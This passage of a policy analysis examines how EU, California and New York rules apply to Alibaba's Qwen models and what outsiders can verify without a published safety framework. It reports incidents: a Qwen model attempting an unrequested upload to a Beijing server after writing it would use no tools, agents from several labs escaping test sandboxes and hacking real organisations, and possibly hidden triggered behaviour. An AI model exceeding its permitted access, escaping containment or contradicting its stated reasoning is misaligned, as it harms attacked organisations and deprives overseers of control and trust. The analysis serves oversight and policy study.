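The guidelines describe two situations in which somebody else becomes responsible. A company that retrains the model becomes the provider of the new version if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For Qwen3.8-Max that would be roughly 0.7 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than most companies would use to adapt a model. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where people may distribute and use its model, whoever brings the model into the EU becomes responsible. Nobody has reported such an exclusion in the licence for Qwen3.8-Max.

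### What the Commission has enforced since August

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, the day Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max. The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). Three percent of annual revenue from Alibaba's cloud business alone would be about $1.1 billion at the September quarter's rate, and the fine could be larger because the limit is based on the provider's whole turnover.

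So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 companies received requests, including some that had stayed out of earlier voluntary talks, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the small Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. It is not known whether Alibaba was among them. If it was, its reply could contain the best available description of how it tests Qwen, but the public might never see it.

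The best-documented requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organisations during the summer. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered those incidents. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), and it is not known to have fined any developer or recalled any model.

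The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). One outside study recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). With so few staff, the office may concentrate on companies whose models have already caused trouble.

Open weights also limit what an order can achieve. The Commission could stop Alibaba from selling Qwen4-Max in Europe, but a recall of Qwen3.8-Max would not disable the copies people had already downloaded.

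### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, comes much closer to directly requiring publication. A "large frontier developer" must write a framework, post it prominently on its website and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets and tests capability thresholds and what the company does when a model might cross one. It must also cover models that only the company's own staff use.

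A company is a large frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Alibaba's revenue is many times that amount, but it probably hasn't reached the compute threshold, which would be the only reason the law doesn't cover it.

If Alibaba crossed that line, SB 53 would apply even to its open-weight models, because the law has no exception for open-source models and counts making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying" as deploying it. Alibaba would have to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk by the day it released the weights. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

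Alibaba would also be unable to excuse itself by arguing that a rival's model is just as dangerous. The law lets a developer disregard information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, but only if the other source is not an AI model of this general kind. Alibaba could cite a textbook, for instance, but not Kimi K3.

SB 53 also bars the developers it covers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could matter for claims like the one Alibaba made in November, that its own tests of Qwen4-Max had found no significant uplift. Radar Digital notes that Reuters did not independently verify that claim. If SB 53 covered Alibaba, California's attorney general could sue over such a statement if it was misleading and Alibaba had no reasonable basis for it.

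#### Reach and penalties

SB 53 applies to companies based outside California, but it does not specify how the state would enforce its duties against a developer in China whose weights Californians download from a third party. Only the attorney general can sue, and American courts generally require a defendant to have some connection with the state. Selling Qwen to customers in California would give Alibaba a much stronger connection than third-party downloads would.

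The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Alibaba's cloud business takes in that much about every 15 minutes, so the fine alone would not worry the company. A public lawsuit might worry it, because Alibaba is trying to keep its American partners' trust while it fights its listing by the Pentagon.

#### The next Qwen model

Alibaba could soon cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It plans a model with five to ten trillion parameters. If the largest version activates about 4% of its parameters for each token, as Qwen3.8-Max does, it would have roughly 400 billion active parameters. Training it on 36 trillion tokens would take about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and training it on about 42 trillion would reach 10²⁶, even before reinforcement learning. A five-trillion-parameter version would need about twice as many tokens to reach the threshold.

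SB 53 covers a company once it has begun training a model and intends to use that much compute, so Alibaba could have to publish a framework under the California law months before it releases the model. It could stay below the threshold by activating a smaller share of the parameters, as it did with Qwen4-Max, though it said it made that change to reduce computing costs.

The threshold may change. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, although American government tests had found them much easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable OpenAI and Anthropic models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions.

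In recommendations published on 18 November 2026, state officials also proposed going further by having California set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training and deployment, and let officials order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). If "all" includes developers that use less than 10²⁶ operations in training, Alibaba would have duties in California whatever its training compute. The legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law.

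### New York and federal law

On the estimates above, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would not cover Alibaba's current models. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act requires large developers to publish safety protocols and uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It also has the same $500 million revenue test and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

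New York's law is more explicit than California's about where it applies. The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A Manhattan bank could bring a Qwen model above the compute threshold under the law by downloading and running it, although the state would still have to enforce the duty to publish against Alibaba. Illinois has a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

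The federal government could override all three states' laws, and President Trump has tried to discourage such laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). The order does not itself repeal any state law. Congress would have to legislate or a court strike the law down, and neither is known to have happened by early December 2026.

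The most relevant proposal in Congress is a draft bill that a Republican and a Democrat in the House released in June. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). But it would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If it passed, Alibaba could be exempt from the state laws but still have to make much the same disclosures to the federal government, depending on how the final text defined a large developer and whether it covered foreign ones.

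## What can outsiders trust about Qwen without a framework?

No law yet requires Alibaba to publish a framework, so banks, regulators and researchers have to judge Qwen on other evidence. That evidence is good enough for many decisions about models already available, such as whether to run Qwen3.8-27B on an isolated server. But it is a poor guide to what Alibaba will test before its next release, or which results would make it delay that release.

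### What a framework adds to other evidence

A good framework lets outsiders know in advance what a developer will test for and who will decide what to do about the results. It also gives them a standard to hold the company to. When OpenAI warned about Astra, for example, readers could look up what "Critical" meant in a document published 16 months earlier.

Without a framework, outsiders can still look for evidence of what a model does and how its developer has behaved so far. Anyone can download an open-weight Qwen model and measure how well it answers questions about hazardous biology. An auditor with access to Alibaba's staff and records could check whether its testers did the work the company describes. Past incidents show how quickly a company notices a problem and whether it tells anyone.

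This evidence is patchy for Qwen. Shanghai AI Laboratory named the six older Qwen models it tested, but CAICT anonymised most of its results. Alibaba has disclosed almost nothing about dangerous-capability tests, and no outside audit of such tests is publicly known.

Alibaba's record on disclosing incidents is mixed. The team behind ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency during training, described the incident candidly, but in a technical paper. The passage seems to have reached a wide audience only on 6 March 2026, when Alexander Long posted it on X. The post quickly drew more than 1.1 million views, according to AI Productivity's *Alibaba's AI Model Spontaneously Started Cryptomining and Hacking During Training*. In October a competitor, not Alibaba, reported the next incident.

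### The Cohere test

On 26 October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing without being asked. Alibaba had released the model with open weights in August as a preview of the Qwen4 architecture. Users had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than three million times by the time of Cohere's report, as Cornelißen noted in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

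Cohere was running the model through CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark in which AI agents do a security analyst's work. The task was to write a rule that detects someone downloading a harmful script with curl, a common file-transfer tool, and then running it. According to Constantin's *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (2026), the model did the following instead:

1. It listed the files in a temporary folder.
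2. It checked which file-transfer tools the machine had.
3. It read the DNS settings, which the machine uses to look up internet addresses.
4. It tried to upload a test string to a bucket (an online storage container) at Alibaba Cloud in Beijing.
5. It checked whether the upload had worked.

The upload contained only the test string, not the file list or the network settings, according to Franzen's *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (2026). Just before these steps, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere's sandbox had no internet connection, so nothing left it.

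Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the model wrote a correct rule when researchers ran the same prompt again. But a service handling ten million agent actions a week could still have up to 100 such attempts, Cohere told Reuters (*Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, AsiaOne, 2026).

Cohere then tried to find out what had triggered the upload. Its researchers gave the model the beginning of one of its own commands and had it complete the line hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model produced an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When the researchers added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common watchlist address belonged to an Alibaba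 service.

#### Why critics doubt that it shows intent

The follow-up figures do not measure how often the model would contact such addresses on its own, because the researchers had already typed most of a network command before the model continued it. Cornelißen adds that the 64 addresses the model produced also included Amazon and Microsoft servers and placeholders.

Several security specialists thought the model might have been testing its own rule. Someone who writes a rule to detect suspicious transfers may first make a harmless transfer to see what appears in the logs. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the rule was meant to detect a download followed by execution, but the model attempted an upload.

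Others suspected that the behaviour was left over from training. If Alibaba trained the model in sandboxes that stored files on Alibaba Cloud, the model could occasionally repeat that behaviour elsewhere. AI developer Eugene Cheah asked whether a future Cohere model that pointed back to Cohere's training environment would deserve the same suspicion. Cohere accepts that this explanation is possible and says it cannot tell whether the behaviour was deliberate.

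Cohere published only one record of the original behaviour, and it ends before the result of the upload command. When Franzen queried the bucket afterwards, Alibaba Cloud replied that it did not exist. The bucket may have existed during the test, but nobody has established who controlled it. Cohere also didn't publish a comparison with its own models or other companies' models, so Qwen may not be unusual.

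Cohere sells its models to businesses and governments that want an alternative to Qwen, and in its post it calls on governments to impose requirements on where models come from. Its co-founder, Nick Frosst, said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". One observed attempt justifies the word "may" but not a suspicion of espionage, since sending a fixed test string once in 100,000 calls would be an unlikely way to steal data.

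Alibaba had not replied publicly by 27 October. Reuters could not reach the company outside business hours, and Cornelißen reports that it did not answer questions from VentureBeat and The Register. One day without a reply means little, but no later reply is known, and Alibaba has since launched Qwen4-Max, which is probably built on the architecture this model previewed.

### What an incident procedure would have settled

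Some frameworks include an incident procedure, which sets out how the company investigates and reports its models' failures. If Alibaba had published such a procedure, outsiders would have answers to some of their questions about this case.

| Question | Would an incident procedure answer it? | What else could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Who at Alibaba investigates? | Yes | A public contact for security reports |
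| How soon must Alibaba respond? | Yes | A deadline in a customer's contract |
| Will Alibaba warn people who downloaded the model? | Yes | A notice on the download page |
| Did Alibaba test for unrequested network access before release? | Only if the framework also lists its tests | Results in the model card |
| Who controlled the bucket? | No | Alibaba Cloud's records |
| Did the model learn the behaviour in training? | No | Training data and logs |
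| Do other companies' models do the same? | No | The same test on those models |

With the procedure, outsiders would have known what to expect from Alibaba, but the most disputed questions are about facts. Even without a framework, Alibaba could answer two of them now by checking who owned the bucket and whether its training environments used similar addresses.

The procedure would also need a broad definition of an incident. California's SB 53 requires the developers it covers to explain how they respond to "critical safety incidents". The law defines these mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A blocked upload of a test string would almost certainly not qualify. It also would not come close to a capability threshold like OpenAI's, so Alibaba could have copied a typical Western framework and still had no duty to respond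 to Cohere.

### Are published frameworks cheap promises?

A sceptic could say that outsiders lose little when a developer has no framework, because companies rewrite their frameworks when the promises become hard to keep. The evidence for this is strong. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had said in 2023 that its first policy would require it to pause training temporarily if its safety procedures fell behind its models.

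OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how a developer's safety commitments can change. The December 2023 version allowed the company to continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was High or lower, and made no exception for competitors' actions. The April 2025 version added an exception for cases where a rival releases a model less carefully.

OpenAI is not known to have used that exception, but the new version is a weaker promise because a competitor can now give OpenAI grounds to relax its own rules.

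#### Break-ins at companies with frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all published frameworks, but these also failed to prevent a series of break-ins in the summer of 2026. Models from all three companies escaped their test environments and hacked real targets outside the tests, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese AI model Kimi escaped its cybersecurity testing environment, researchers say*. A model in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute did the same.

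OpenAI's case was the largest. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Any safeguards OpenAI had put around this evaluation failed to contain the agents.

Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during security tests. According to the newsletter LobsterBlog, one took login details for a working database, and another uploaded malware to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The newest of the three stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs, reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise.

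The testing that frameworks require creates some of the danger. To measure what a model can do, developers make it less likely to refuse, give it tools and have it attack a target. If the sandbox has a flaw, the model can end up attacking real systems. Alibaba would face the same problem if it began testing Qwen this way, and ROME had already left its sandbox during ordinary training.

These incidents don't show that companies with frameworks are less safe than Alibaba, because those companies test more and so have more chances both to have such failures and to notice them. Moonshot had no known framework, and its Kimi K3 model also got out of a badly configured test environment. Kimi K3 did not try to hack anything, but Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) points out that this may not mean it is safer, because the answers to its test were freely available online.

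#### What a written promise is still worth

The best reply to the sceptic is that people can see when a company weakens a written promise. Because earlier promises were on record, the Future of Life Institute could name four companies that had retreated from theirs. Alibaba has never published a threshold for Qwen, so nobody can accuse it of weakening one.

OpenAI's framework also had drawbacks for the company, as the restrictions on Astra showed. A company that treated the framework as mere publicity would have had good reason to interpret the threshold more leniently.

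But seeing a company back down has limited value if nobody can punish it for doing so. Criticism did not stop any of the four from changing their pledges. Customers can move to a competitor, but the other leading developers have weakened their pledges too. A law like SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it has published, although the company can still revise it.

Outsiders can also compare two versions of a document much more easily than they can check whether staff followed either one. Much of what they know about the Hugging Face break-in comes from later investigations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, for an independent assessment. Hugging Face had its own logs, so OpenAI could hardly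 have kept the attack secret, but it did not have to let outsiders examine its agents' reasoning.

Alibaba could likewise publish an independent report on the Cohere case without first writing a framework. Customers would learn more about the incident from that report than from a framework. A framework would be more useful before the next release, when there is no incident to report on yet and outsiders want to know which risks Alibaba is checking for.

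Outsiders can criticise a company that has a framework each time it fails to follow it, but they can criticise Alibaba only for not having one. If they treat such a failure as equal to having no framework, they give other companies a reason not to publish one.

### What open weights let outsiders check

Supporters of open models can argue that users don't need Alibaba's promises to trust Qwen, because anyone can download the models and test them. The Cohere case partly supports this. A competitor ran the model in its own sandbox, found a fault, and released a record of the behaviour and a script, so critics could show within hours where the evidence was weak.

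Open weights have other advantages. A downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it, so a test result from March still applies in June. Users can also keep their data on their own machines. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, commercially hosted models were unhelpful because details of the attack set off their guardrails. The company ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. Lawfare quotes Hugging Face as saying it did in hours what would usually take days.

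Self-hosting does not make a model harmless, though. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* disputes the common assumption that "our data can't leave the building" when a business runs the weights on its own servers. An agent with access to a command line and the internet can send data anywhere. But Cohere's sandbox stopped the upload, so the test also showed that a user can contain such an agent without trusting its developer.

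#### Rare and hidden behaviour

Testing is much better at finding common behaviour than rare behaviour. If a model does something with probability *p* on each call, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the model made an unrequested upload with a probability of one in 100,000 per call, a customer who made 10,000 test calls would have only about a 10% chance of seeing one. A 95% chance would take about 300,000 calls.

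A deliberately hidden behaviour would be even harder to find, because it might appear only after a particular phrase or date. Researchers cannot tell what a model will do by reading its weights, which are billions of unlabelled numbers. They can look for the source of a behaviour in training data, but Alibaba does not release that data. The *Alibaba Transparency Report* from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. Alibaba had stated how many tokens and languages it used for Qwen3, but had not disclosed enough about how it obtained the text.

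Size is another obstacle. Few researchers have the servers to run Qwen3.8-Max, so the right to test a model mostly helps those who have large budgets or are testing smaller models.

#### Testing after release

Outsiders can usually start testing a Qwen model only after Alibaba has published the weights. Their findings therefore come too late to prevent the release, and, as Hadley points out in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), nobody can recall the model.

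Attackers may also use a version without the safety controls. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes this danger for GLM-5.2. A careful tester would therefore measure a modified version as well as the original. A framework can require the developer to do this while the result can still affect the decision to release the model.

#### Closed models and future releases

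Most of these advantages don't apply to Qwen4-Max. Outsiders can send it questions through Alibaba's service, but they cannot retrain it to find out what knowledge its refusals conceal. Alibaba's filters may block a test question, so a tester might not know whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. Alibaba could also change the model after a test, which might make the result outdated.

Customers who want to know the most harmful things Qwen4-Max can do have to rely on Alibaba or on testers Alibaba gives special access. Outsiders can examine Qwen4-Max less than any other Qwen model, so a framework covering it would be the most useful to them.

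Tests on today's open models also reveal little about later ones. Moonshot's Kimi model more than doubled its score on a hacking test from one generation to the next, despite the company's filtering. If a similar jump occurred between two Qwen models, the older result would offer no reassurance about the newer model.

Future Qwen models may not be open. *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, urged the World AI Conference in July to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but warned about the advance of AI in the same speech. A customer who trusts Qwen because they can download and test each version would need a new basis for that trust if Alibaba stopped publishing weights, or if Beijing's talks with developers led to limits on foreign access.

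### What a business, a regulator and a researcher can conclude

A business can reasonably use an open-weight Qwen model for many ordinary tasks if it controls the environment the model runs in. Cornelißen sees no acute problem with running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a local chatbot without tools. For agents, he recommends allowing outgoing traffic only to approved addresses, blocking the address that supplies cloud access keys, and logging every tool call, including blocked ones. These precautions make sense for any company's agents. The model's written reasoning is not a reliable warning, because in Cohere's test it contradicted the model's actions.

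A business that uses Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's service has to trust the company more. A contract can give it some of what a framework would offer, such as notice before Alibaba changes the model, a deadline for reporting incidents, and a named contact. Good results on its own tasks don't show that the model is safe when others use it. A bank may reasonably decide that it doesn't need to assess the risk of biological weapons, but a government buyer or a university with a virology laboratory should ask Alibaba for its test results.

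Regulators have to care about how other people use Qwen. The missing framework doesn't show that Qwen is dangerous or that Alibaba does no testing, but regulators also have no published basis for assuming that Alibaba would hold back a dangerous model. Their best option for open-weight models is to test them quickly, since anyone who wants to misuse one can download it the day it is released. To test Qwen4-Max, they need Alibaba's cooperation or legal powers such as the European Commission's.

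A ban would be a blunt response to this uncertainty. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises Britain not to follow if the United States tightens its restrictions on Chinese AI, and argues that some American measures do little to govern what the technology can do. A regulator could instead require every developer to publish test results before it can enter the market or win public contracts. This would also cover a company like Mistral, which has no framework but attracts less suspicion.

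A safety researcher can draw firmer conclusions about particular Qwen models than about Alibaba. The obvious next step is to run Cohere's task on Qwen and several other models without typing part of the command for them. If Qwen attempted an unrequested upload once in 100,000 calls and another model once in 200,000, the researcher would need about five million calls to each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Alibaba might get an answer with less work by searching its training data for the Beijing address.
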